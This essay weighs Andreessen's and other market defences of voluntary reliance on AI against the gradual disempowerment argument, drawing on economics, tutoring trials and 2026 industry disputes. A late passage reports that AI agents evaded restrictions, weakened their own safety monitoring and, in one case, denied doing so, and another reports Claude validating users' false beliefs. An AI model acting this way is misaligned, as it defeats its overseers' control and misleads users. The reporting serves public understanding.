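# Techno-optimist and market defences of voluntary reliance on AI

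## The worry about handing decisions to AI, and why consent is disputed

Voluntary reliance on AI is a person's or firm's uncoerced choice to use AI for work, advice or decisions. A student who asks a chatbot to plan an essay relies on AI voluntarily, and so does a bank that lets software decide who gets a loan. Several prominent writers on technology and economics defend such choices. Their critics often grant that a single choice may be sensible, but worry about the combined effect of very many.

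The defenders include Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, and Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University and longtime blogger. They also include the founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that began online in 2022 and wants AI and markets to develop as fast as possible. These writers differ a lot in tone and in how much they promise, but they all think that people who choose to use AI, and to let it decide things for them, act legitimately and mostly benefit.

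### The gradual disempowerment argument

In January 2025, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and several co-authors named the critics' worry "gradual disempowerment". They meant that humans could lose influence over economies, states and culture as AI replaces people in many small steps, without a sudden takeover. A version of their argument appeared later that year at the machine-learning conference ICML as *Position*.

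They start from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because these systems cannot run without them. In places they make the stronger claim that the fit between these systems and human interests has been stable only because the systems needed human participation. Employers need workers and therefore have to pay them. A government that lives on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep those citizens healthy and to listen to them.

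*Position* expects machines to become more competitive than people in almost every social function, including decision-making, art and companionship as well as ordinary labour. A manager who keeps people in jobs that software does better pays more for worse work, and eventually loses business to managers who use the software. Officials and publishers face similar pressure, and over time those who go along with it replace those who resist.

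Kulveit, Douglas and their co-authors doubt that people could use one system to repair the damage in another, for instance by voting for laws that protect wages. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit on lobbying and on swaying public opinion, and the resulting policies bring them more profit. A state that draws its revenue mainly from AI companies has less reason to care whether its citizens have a voice, and it may also have AI tools for shaping what they read and believe, which makes it harder for them to organise. Damage in one system thus spreads to the others, and the researchers think the end state could be permanent.

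This sequence could happen without coercion, a disobedient AI or a plot. David Duvenaud, a co-author and a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told Robert Wiblin in an August 2025 interview that the danger would remain even if every AI faithfully pursued its operator's goals. Duvenaud put the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80%, a personal judgement not based on any model or data set.

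One objection is that a faithful AI would warn its owners where things are heading, so they could change course. The co-authors reply that the warning may be enough where competitors can coordinate easily, but where coordination is hard, competitors may go ahead even though they know the danger. A second objection is that power will shift, but to a small group of human owners, which would be a different problem with different remedies. Andreessen's claim that people own and control AI fits the first objection. Cowen has replied to the paper directly and remains unconvinced by it.

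People who take the problem seriously also disagree about it. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile from an organisation that gives career advice, treats the risk as potentially very important while recording disagreement about how serious it is and uncertainty about what anyone could do. *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique from August 2026, points out that the gradual scenarios all assume technology keeps advancing without interruption while people lose their influence. The argument depends heavily on this assumption, because if the social disruption also slowed the technology down, people would have more time to react than the scenarios allow.

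### A hundred firms

Choices that are good for each chooser can be bad for all of them. Suppose there are 100 firms, and each one that delegates its decisions to AI gains 5 units of profit but imposes a loss of 0.1 units on every firm, including itself. The loss might represent customers who have lost their wages, or a public with slightly less say over the rules of the market.

Delegating gains a firm 5 and loses it 0.1, a net gain of 4.9 whatever the other 99 firms do. So every firm delegates. Each then loses 10 from the 100 delegations combined and ends at 5 − 10 = −5.

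| Firms that delegate | Result for a firm that delegates | Result for a firm that holds out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| 50 | 0 | −5 |
| 100 | −5 | – |

A firm that delegates is always 5 ahead of one that holds out, so a manager who compares the two groups will correctly conclude that delegating benefits the firm. If the other 99 firms delegated, a single holdout would end at −9.9. All the firms would be better off if none delegated, but each would gain 4.9 by breaking an agreement not to. No one in the example is forced, deceived or mistaken.

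With 100 firms, the break-even cost is 0.05, because 100 × 0.05 equals the gain of 5. At any lower cost, every firm gains when all of them delegate, and a rule against delegating would make them all poorer.

The example assumes that AI use has an external cost, meaning a cost to people who had no part in the choice, but gives no evidence for it. The two sides dispute whether this cost exists and how large it is. A defender can deny it, estimate it below the break-even point, or cite benefits the example leaves out, such as cheaper goods for the firms' customers. A critic has to show that the cost is real and large enough, which is difficult while most of the predicted harm lies in the future.

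### What consent would have to cover

Anyone defending voluntary reliance on AI has to answer three separate questions: whether each choice is free and informed, whether it benefits the chooser, and whether consenting to one's own choice also means consenting to the combined result of everyone's choices. People can easily mistake a convincing answer to one for an answer to all three.

Freedom is a matter of degree in the hundred-firm example. No one threatens the firms, but a firm that declines may not survive, and people have long disagreed about whether such pressure makes a choice less free. Whether a choice is informed is easier to study. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) described research by Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, in which 86% of participants followed Claude's advice but only a small fraction acknowledged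 that Claude had played a role in their decision. The advice may have been good, and following good advice is sensible, but people who do not notice an influence can hardly have weighed it.

Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argued that extended use of AI wears down the skills people need to oversee it. This position paper draws on earlier work about automation and offers an argument and some design proposals more than new measurements. If the argument is right, someone who could judge an AI system well in the first month may be poorly placed to decide, two years later, whether to keep it.

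Whether the chooser benefits depends partly on what counts as a benefit. In an October 2026 column, the *New York Times* writer Ezra Klein imagined a button that would bring great wealth, new cures and freedom from drudgery, but also a world that people would barely understand and could no longer control. Klein leaned, uneasily, towards not pressing it, arguing that people want recognition and struggle as well as prosperity. Fondacaro (2026), in *Would I Press the AI Button?*, replied that this is how the choice looks to people at the top of the intellectual hierarchy. Fondacaro argued that most people already live among systems that others understand better than they do, and that for them the institutions and markets into which AI arrives matter more than how clever it gets.

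Klein's button also differs from real life because one person presses it on behalf of everyone. Actual users make thousands of small choices, each with a visible gain and an almost invisible share of the harm. In the hundred-firm example, each firm agrees to its own delegation but not to the outcome of −5.

Defenders can fairly reply that ordinary markets produce many joint results that nobody voted for. A town's shoppers may close its bookshop by buying online, and few people think each shopper needed the town's permission. Critics answer that a town that regrets losing its bookshop can still do something about it, whereas gradual disempowerment would take away the means of doing so. Some people also made no choice at all, such as applicants whose loans a bank's software refuses, and the bank's consent does not count as theirs.

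### The dispute in the autumn of 2026

By late 2026 this argument had spread well beyond specialist papers. On October 19 CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* covered gradual disempowerment, opening with the digital assistants that Meta, Google and OpenAI had been releasing. One researcher in the report called it "a civilization-scale problem". *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI* (Landymore, 2026) recounts that Jay Chooi, another CBS interviewee, who heads a company that evaluates workplace robots, put it first on a personal list of concerns. Coverage like this shows that the idea has spread but doesn't indicate how likely the outcome is.

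Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, gave a lecture at Harvard urging the audience to reject a "silent consensus" in the AI industry that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. Ball later published the lecture as an essay expressing personal views, *The Silent Consensus* (2026). According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said that people in the industry share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they agree it is good. This matters for consent, because someone who goes along with a change because it seems unstoppable has not endorsed it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with a builder of AI at a large laboratory who did not prefer permanent rule by a benevolent AI, but to whom there seemed to be no other option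 except perhaps death.

The dispute became a public quarrel between companies on November 25. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for the news site Axios that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI (AI that far surpasses human intelligence), and in many cases should. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions and also cited public remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

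The reasoning behind such a handover, as Mills described it, resembles the defence of voluntary reliance. Once self-driving cars are statistically safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive less, and perhaps not at all. Once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it begins to look irrational or even unethical. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, objected to any "handover" of society, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said people should have agency over the future.

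Amodei replied the same day and called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported the reply for *Newsweek*, along with Axios's statement that it stood by its story. Amodei compared rule by AI to autocracy and argued that even if a central authority made decisions more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination.

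He then separated governing from doing tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, quoted him as saying that handing governance to AI would be "a terrible idea", but that his view of letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish was "mixed". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reported that he considered more freedom for AI clearly desirable in many such cases because it would save lives.

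This distinction deals with a formal transfer of power. It is less useful against gradual disempowerment, which happens task by task and never requires anyone to hand over a government. However, Constantin reported that Amodei would consider some limits on the tasks AI does, by slowing or stopping some deployments so that people could adapt to job losses, and by restricting how independently AI builds the next generation of AI. Both limits respond to effects on society at large, so an employer and a software vendor who were content with their bargain would have no reason to ask for them.

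Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, and Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed. The executives' stated positions are close. Altman had already called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" that month, the same phrase Amodei used about governance. Their companies all sell AI, and Anthropic had gone public only the week before, so the executives' statements are weak evidence of what the companies will do.

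Some observers did not accept the disavowals. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that one could reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's own writing, and that other Anthropic leaders had been more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thought most AI companies knew that a handover was deeply unwanted but had no better plan. The only alternative he considered no worse was not building superintelligent AI.

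OpenAI set out its position on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that AI should maximise human empowerment, and accepted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also wrote that commercial competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Kulveit, Douglas and their co-authors would agree that competition gives people choice, but in their account it also means that anyone who chooses to hold back loses out.

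## Andreessen's "Why AI Will Save the World"

Andreessen (2023) appealed to competition before OpenAI did, at greater length and much more stridently. *Why AI Will Save the World* argued that companies should build AI as fast as they can and that the market would spread the benefits to everyone. His venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, published the essay on June 6, 2023, about six months after ChatGPT came out. Much of the nearly 7,000-word essay is invective (Andreessen calls the concern about AI risk a cult), but it also makes a coherent argument.

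Andreessen describes AI as a computer program that people own and control like any other technology. He argues that intelligence improves almost everything people care about, from health and income to parenting, and that AI adds to the intelligence each person can draw on. Every child will have an "infinitely patient" tutor, he predicts, and every adult will have an assistant that also acts as a coach, adviser and therapist. Political and business leaders will have one too, which he thinks may be the most important use because their decisions affect so many people.

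Andreessen argues that AI tools will reach everyone because sellers make the most money in the largest market. Tesla started with an expensive sports car and used the proceeds to build cheaper cars, and Elon Musk became far richer than he would have by selling only to the rich. Andreessen expects AI companies to compete to cut prices too, so that their customers "capture most of the generated value".

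Andreessen considers five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, or help bad people do bad things. He accepts only the last, and would address it with existing criminal law and AI built for defence. Gradual disempowerment is not on the list, since the paper that named it came out 19 months later, but several of his arguments are relevant to it.

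### Who gets the value

Andreessen supports the claim about customers with a link to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), which summarizes a paper by the Yale economist William Nordhaus. Nordhaus estimated that innovators captured about 2.2% of the total surplus from innovation in American business outside farming between 1948 and 2001. The surplus is roughly what innovations are worth to society beyond the cost of producing them. The rest of it went to everyone else, largely through lower prices. Marginal Revolution's *The returns from innovation* (2004), a post on the blog that Cowen co-founded, quoted a fellow economist who found it "astounding" that the figure was so small.

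The estimate comes from a model of the profits that innovators earn above a normal return on their investment and risk. Nordhaus put the innovator's share of the surplus at 7% in the first year and assumed, based on the data, that these extra profits then shrink by about 20% a year as patents expire and competitors copy. On an innovation worth $100 a year, the innovator would keep $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and about 75 cents in the eleventh, while the benefit to everyone else continued. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), Nordhaus added estimates for major industries and reached the same conclusion.

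This is good support for what Andreessen says about the past, but it is an average, and the share varies a lot between industries. Drug companies with strong patents may keep a large part of the gains, while weather forecasters keep almost none. AI could fall near either extreme, depending on how easily rivals can copy the best models. The "customers" also include businesses. When a company buys software to replace its call centre, the savings reach the public only if competition forces it to lower its prices.

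Even if AI repeats the historical pattern exactly, a large consumer surplus doesn't show that users keep any influence. Suppose someone pays $20 a month for an AI assistant that is worth $300 a month to them. They would lose the $280 surplus by giving the assistant up, so a larger surplus makes it harder to stop using it. Competition solves part of this problem, because a customer who dislikes one vendor can switch to another at about the same price. But switching doesn't help someone who wants to rely less on AI, and it gives customers little influence over practices that all vendors share.

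### Jobs, income and leverage

Andreessen's argument about jobs starts by rejecting the "lump of labour" fallacy, the idea that an economy contains a fixed amount of work for people and machines to divide. When machines make production cheaper, prices fall, buyers spend the savings on other things, and firms hire people to make them. Wages rise too, because a worker with better tools produces more, and if one employer won't pay for the extra output, another will. Andreessen notes that by late 2019, after panics over outsourcing in the 2000s and automation in the 2010s, the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever before.

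He then supposes that AI replaces all existing human labour. He argues that prices would drop to almost nothing, and entrepreneurs would start new industries and employ people and AI as fast as they could. If AI took over those jobs as well, the cycle would repeat, and the economy would grow until it reached a "material utopia".

The wage argument works when a machine makes a worker more productive, but if a machine can do the entire job for a dollar an hour, employers have little reason to pay a person more than that. An economist could reply that people would still find work where the machines' advantage was smallest, as long as machines were scarce and had more valuable things to do. Andreessen can't easily use this reply, because he expects AI to be "like air" and available everywhere. People who had only their labour to sell would need another source of income, such as shares or payments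 from the state, and he doesn't discuss where it would come from.

Even if Andreessen is right about the utopia, he has answered a worry about income, whereas the disempowerment argument is about the leverage people have because others need their work. Someone who lives comfortably on nearly free goods may be richer than any worker today, but they cannot threaten to strike and would have no means of objecting if those comforts later shrank.

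Labour's share of national income is a rough measure of how much an economy pays for human work. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (*International Business Times*, December 2026) reported that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, which put the year on track to be the first below half since records began in 1929. The figure doesn't show that AI caused the decline, and labour's share can fall without pay falling. If total income rises from 100 to 104 while labour's share slips from 50.5% to 49.6%, workers' income still grows from 50.5 to about 51.6. Andreessen's prediction of higher wages could therefore come true even as labour's share fell.

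### Whether AI empowers the people who use it

The promise of a tutor for every child is the easiest part of the essay to check, because researchers have run randomised trials of AI tutors. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, tested a custom AI tutor on 194 students in a Harvard physics course. In the first week, one group studied surface tension at home with the tutor, while the other learned it in a class that combined group work with instructor feedback. The groups swapped the next week for a lesson on fluid flow.

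The median score rose from 2.75 before the lessons to 4.5 with the tutor and 3.5 with the class, so the gain with the tutor was more than twice as large. The typical student spent 49 minutes with the tutor, compared with 60 in class. The journal version, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), reports more cautiously that students learned "significantly more" with the tutor. The trial covered only two lessons at a very selective university and tested students straight afterwards, so it provides little evidence of what they remember months later.

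The Harvard tutor was also very different from an ordinary chatbot. Kestin and colleagues gave it worked solutions so that it would not have to produce its own, and built the platform to take students through each problem one part at a time. KQED reported that the tutor was told to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer.

A larger trial shows what can happen without such precautions. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned whole classrooms, with nearly a thousand high school students in total, to use a plain chat interface to GPT-4, a version with safeguards, or no AI. Each classroom had four 90-minute practice sessions on different maths topics. The students were in Turkey, and the safeguarded version gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business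 school where several of the researchers work.

During practice, students with the plain chatbot scored 48% better than the group without AI, and those with the safeguarded tutor scored 127% better. When the researchers then tested everyone without AI, students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% worse than those who had practised without it. The safeguards removed most of this harm. The Hechinger Report adds that students did not think ChatGPT had made them learn less, even though it had.

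Both trials used GPT-4, which is old by now, and a stronger model could be a better teacher or a more tempting shortcut. Still, they suggest that the tutor Andreessen describes is possible, but that access to a capable model is not enough to produce one. A student who feels helped and scores well on practice problems has no obvious reason to ask for a version that gives fewer answers. A seller competing for that student's approval has little reason to insist on it, although schools and parents might.

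One person's use of AI can also harm others. FutureEd describes an experiment by Alp Sungu, one of the researchers on the Turkish trial, and others with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students in spring 2025. They gave a random selection of the teachers an AI assistant for 10 weeks, which the teachers used mostly to write lecture notes, assignments and exams. Their students rated their classes as less enjoyable, interesting and important than the comparison group did. These are ratings, not test scores, but they suggest harm to students who had no part in their teachers' decisions about how to use the tool.

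For adults, the best evidence comes from ordinary chatbot use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and two co-authors, Douglas and Duvenaud, also worked on the gradual disempowerment paper. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, with value judgements that were not really their own, or with actions that went against their values. Their definition of harm does not include relying on AI. It also does not include losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars once GPS is better, unless the person needed that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values.

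One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. In a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly lenient standard when there are only four levels. In its own summary of the research, Anthropic puts the rate of severe cases at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and less than 1% of those about software.

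So Andreessen is right about the typical conversation. But chatbots are so widely used that rare problems affect many people. At 100 million conversations a day, the rate for severely distorted beliefs would mean about 76,000 cases. In the worst conversations Sharma and colleagues studied, Claude told users that their fears of being watched and persecuted were correct, or wrote messages to partners and relatives that users sent and then regretted. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, since they saw single conversations and rarely learned what users did next.

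They also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were below average where users appeared to have acted on Claude's moral judgements or scripts, often with regret. But users who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably. People who leave ratings may not be typical, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer.

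This is awkward for an argument that relies on sellers competing to please buyers, because some buyers like conversations that mislead them. It doesn't follow that companies train their models to mislead. Sharma and colleagues used 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers to test a preference model, which developers use in training to predict which answers people will prefer. Choosing answers by the model's scores barely changed the rate of disempowering answers. Commercial training may therefore do little to cause or fix the problem.

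Anthropic observes that users were "voluntarily ceding" their agency by asking what to do and usually accepting the answer. Nobody forced them, so the defence of free choice holds, but their later regrets suggest that some did not understand what they were choosing. These observations do not measure humanity's collective influence. Sharma and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, a possible connection in which people who rely on AI in this way outcompete those who don't, and important work gradually moves away from what anyone values.

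### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen expects attempts to regulate AI to backfire, and he explains why with an old idea from economics about the two groups that supported Prohibition in the United States in the 1920s. Baptists sincerely believed that drink was ruining society, and bootleggers got rich selling it illegally once the law had closed their legal competitors. In AI, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear a disaster, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from rules that kept out startups and open-source developers. Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win, even when the Baptists are right. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Congress passed it to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but he says it left the same banks much larger.

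The charge returned in November 2026, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing for the most advanced AI developers and let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). A rich company can bear the cost of such rules more easily than a poor one. But Amodei aimed the plan at frontier laboratories, including his own, and it would make them wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next, which a company looking only for protection from startups probably would not have requested.

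Andreessen also has a financial stake in AI. He ends the essay by saying that he and his firm are "thrilled to back" as many AI engineers as they can. In marginal notes on the essay, the critic Alan Jacobs called it deeply ironic that someone who accuses AI's critics of being motivated by money gets paid more the more AI succeeds. Motives on either side show little about whose arguments are right, and Andreessen himself agrees that the arguments deserve an answer on their merits.

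The bootlegger argument is a serious warning about remedies, but it doesn't show that there is no problem to remedy. In the hundred-firm example, every firm would still end at −5 if the only available rule were a corrupt one. The argument is also in tension with the rest of the essay, because Andreessen believes that large companies can turn a government's rules to their own advantage. Kulveit, Douglas and their co-authors expect this to be one way the public loses influence as AI companies grow richer.

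### Power and control

Andreessen is optimistic about AI, but he worries a great deal about who will control it. He thinks AI will probably become "the control layer for everything in the world", and that the rules for it may matter more than anything ever has. He fears that a small group of activists and officials will decide what AI may say. He also fears that China's government will use AI to control its own population and spread the same system abroad. He calls Chinese dominance in AI the greatest risk.

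Andreessen wants companies, scientists and governments to counter China by working together for Western dominance, "including ultimately inside China itself". Guzman (2023), reporting on the essay for *Fortune*, quoted the slogan Andreessen borrowed from Ronald Reagan, "We win, they lose."

Ten days after the essay appeared, Andreessen's firm promoted a conversation about it, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (Andreessen and Casado, 2023), as an explanation of why the free market should decide AI's future. A national campaign for dominance is hard to reconcile with that view, because it requires people to adopt AI quickly whether or not they would have chosen to. Andreessen does want the West to drive AI into its economy "as fast and hard as we possibly can". The idea of a control layer raises a similar difficulty. People who decline to use a chatbot still can't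 easily avoid the systems that run their bank, hospital and tax office. As AI becomes more important, people's own choices determine less of its effect on their lives.

Andreessen is less worried about control of the machines themselves. In 2023 he wrote that AI has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will. By 2026, AI companies were reporting behaviour that does not fit this comparison well. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

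That same month, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News covered the cases in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). OpenAI said the cause could be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

Both reports weaken Andreessen's assurance that people control AI as they control other tools, since an agent can escape its operator's control for a while whether or not it "wants" anything. Neither shows an AI that wants to kill anyone, which was the fear he set out to mock. The disempowerment argument doesn't depend on agents escaping control, but such escapes make it less safe to assume that people could take back a task whenever they liked.

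By June 2026 Andreessen's view of the technology had changed. Hale (2026), in *We crossed that about 3 months ago*, reported that he had told the podcaster Joe Rogan that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, had already arrived. He also warned of an "AI vampire", which added at least one caveat to his optimism. In his 2023 essay he had reassured readers by comparing AI with looms, cars and electricity, none of which could do most of the thinking that people do for a living. He treated the replacement of all human labour as a thought experiment, which he ended with "We should be so lucky." If he is right that general intelligence is here, the question of what leverage people would have after such a replacement is much less hypothetical.

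## The Techno-Optimist Manifesto and effective accelerationism

Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, extended his defence of AI to technology and markets in general. He published it on October 16, four months after *Why AI Will Save the World*, and wrote much of it as a creed, in short paragraphs that begin "We believe". He calls techno-optimism a material philosophy and denies that it is political or utopian. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, disagreed the next day. The manifesto is at least political, since Andreessen's list of enemies includes central planning, "tech ethics" and "social responsibility".

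### Markets and dispersed knowledge

Andreessen's case for markets starts with a single sale, in which a willing buyer and a willing seller both gain or there is no deal. He then extends the argument to society as a whole, calling markets "an inherently individualistic way to achieve superior collective outcomes". Critics of voluntary reliance dispute this step from individual gain to collective benefit.

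He supports it with an argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that no planner could gather the knowledge an economy runs on, because it is scattered among millions of people. Prices let people respond to conditions they don't know about. In Hayek's best-known example, tin becomes scarce somewhere in the world, its price rises, and users everywhere start saving tin without knowing why. Andreessen goes further than Hayek, claiming that the centre "knows nothing".

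But a price only reflects costs that someone has to pay. A firm deciding whether to replace its accountants with software compares their salaries with the subscription fee. Any loss of the public's influence over government is an external cost with no price, so the firm ignores it. Hayek's argument is still a problem for critics, because a regulator who wanted to tax that cost would have to estimate it, and would probably do so badly.

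The argument also works only if the people closest to a decision make it. If thousands of firms hand their purchasing and hiring to the same few AI models, decisions that used to draw on many people's local knowledge will come to depend on a handful of developers. A follower of Hayek might worry about this more than Andreessen does.

### Whether the machine serves people

The manifesto calls the way markets and technology drive each other's growth the "techno-capital machine", a term Andreessen takes from the philosopher Nick Land. Land's writing is much darker and treats capitalism as a process that leaves humanity behind. Andreessen insists on the opposite: "The techno-capital machine works for us." His evidence is mainly economic. He argues that everybody gains because prices fall and everybody buys things, and he repeats Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only a small share of the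 value they create.

Andreessen mostly just asserts that people have always controlled technology and always will. Yet near the end of the manifesto he considers the complaint that technology takes away choice because machines make decisions for people. He calls this "undoubtedly true", but thinks the freedom that comes with material abundance more than makes up for it.

In this important concession, Andreessen compares two kinds of freedom: the range of lives a person can afford and the say a person has in decisions. Someone who owns a washing machine and can fly cheaply to Lisbon has gained many more ways to live and given up hardly any say in decisions. The trade may be worse if people also give up their say in who gets a loan or what the law requires, because they may need that say to keep the abundance.

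Andreessen also worries about disempowerment. He rejects a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, because it would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state". He writes that people are meant to be useful and proud. Kulveit, Douglas and their co-authors would recognise the fear of depending on a state that doesn't need its citizens. Andreessen doesn't oppose all support, and says that profits pay for a welfare system that protects the vulnerable, but he relies on work to keep most people independent.

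He says comparative advantage guarantees high employment at any level of technology. This is the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others. Suppose a machine can produce 100 reports or 10 meals in an hour, while a person can produce one report or one meal. Each meal the machine cooks means 10 fewer reports, while each meal the person cooks means only one fewer, so it makes sense for the person to cook even though the machine is better at both jobs.

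A machine can produce a meal for 10 cents, so nobody will pay the cook more than 10 cents an hour. That wage still buys a meal, but it won't cover the rent if the landlord could lease the site to a data centre. And if the cook quits, the employer can get the same meals from a machine at the same price. The principle supports Andreessen's claim that people could find something useful to do, but it doesn't guarantee that they could live on the pay or that anyone would have to listen to them.

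### The charge that delay kills

Andreessen also claims that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that letting people die when AI could have saved them is "a form of murder". The first claim is plausible. If AI would lead to treatments that save 100,000 people a year, a year's delay would mean 100,000 more deaths.

A complete account would also include any deaths the delay prevents. About eight billion people are alive, so the delay in this example would prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 1 in 80,000. People disagree about whether a delay would lower that risk, and some think it would raise the risk by letting a less careful developer take the lead. Andreessen does not make this comparison, because he lists "existential risk" among the slogans of a campaign against technology.

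The word "murder" is harder to defend, since murder normally requires an intention to kill, and a regulator who asks for another safety trial doesn't intend to kill anyone. The charge also fits badly with a defence of free choice, because if slowing AI is murder, a hospital whose doctors and patients freely choose to wait seems to be doing something terrible.

### From free choices to a just result

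Andreessen says he wants to take people as they are and liberate them "to make their own choices". He never explains why the combined result of those choices would be legitimate, as opposed to prosperous. The best-known argument that it would be legitimate comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Andreessen doesn't cite Nozick or include him among the more than 50 "patron saints" listed at the end of the manifesto, so what follows is a reconstruction of how a defender could fill the gap.

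Nozick's principle is that "whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just". He asks readers to imagine any distribution of wealth they consider fair. A million basketball fans then each pay 25 cents extra to watch Wilt Chamberlain play, which earns him $250,000. The fans were entitled to their money and chose to spend it this way. People who stayed at home still have what they had before. Nozick concludes that nobody has grounds for complaint, even though the new distribution is much less equal.

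Applied to AI, the argument would be that if people own their money and firms own their businesses, and each freely chooses to rely on AI, the resulting society is just, whatever it looks like and even if no one voted for it.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied in 1977 that the people who stayed at home may have lost something. What a person can do with their share depends on what others hold, and a very rich Chamberlain may have power over people who never bought a ticket, including children not yet born. Cohen also doubted that the fans had agreed to the result, because they agreed only to pay 25 cents for a game and might have refused if they had thought about the kind of society they were helping to create.

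Both points apply to AI. A nurse who has never used a chatbot keeps her savings, skills and vote when other people adopt AI. But if employers stop needing workers and governments stop needing workers' taxes, her skills and vote become less valuable to her without her consent.

Nozick had already answered this kind of complaint in his book. He imagines 26 women and 26 men who all want to marry and agree on how desirable each person is. The most desirable pair marry, then the next, until the last two can only choose each other or stay single. He argues that their choice is still voluntary because everyone who narrowed their options had a right to do so. If every choice needed the consent of everyone it affected, nobody could marry, move house or open a shop.

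This reply is strong when other people's choices merely leave someone with fewer options, but weaker when they put someone under another's power, which was Cohen's concern. Nozick himself accepted that if every waterhole in a desert but one dries up, the owner of the last one may not charge whatever he likes. He expected such cases to be very rare in free markets, but a world in which people depended on a few AI systems that they couldn't influence might be one.

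Pro-technology writers sometimes avoid the problem by speaking of a collective choice. In *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, for example, the economics blogger Noah Smith notes that people have chosen to have fewer children as technology has advanced, and adds that if a shrinking population is "what we decide we want, then so be it". But couples decide how many children to have without anyone deciding the size of the world's population.

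### The tenets of effective accelerationism

The first two names on Andreessen's list of patron saints are @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, pseudonymous accounts that helped found effective accelerationism. *Forbes* revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and now runs the hardware company Extropic (Reason, *Guillaume Verdon*, 2024). In 2022, Beff Jezos and Bayeslord set out the movement's ideas in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of points in which they tried to derive a philosophy from physics.

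Verdon and Bayeslord begin with the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis that matter exposed to a source of energy tends to rearrange itself into forms that absorb and use up more of that energy. They conclude that the universe favours futures in which matter captures ever more free energy (energy that can do work). They see life as one result, because living things gather energy and copy themselves. They see intelligence as a faster version of the same process, because it lets an organism find resources without waiting for evolution.

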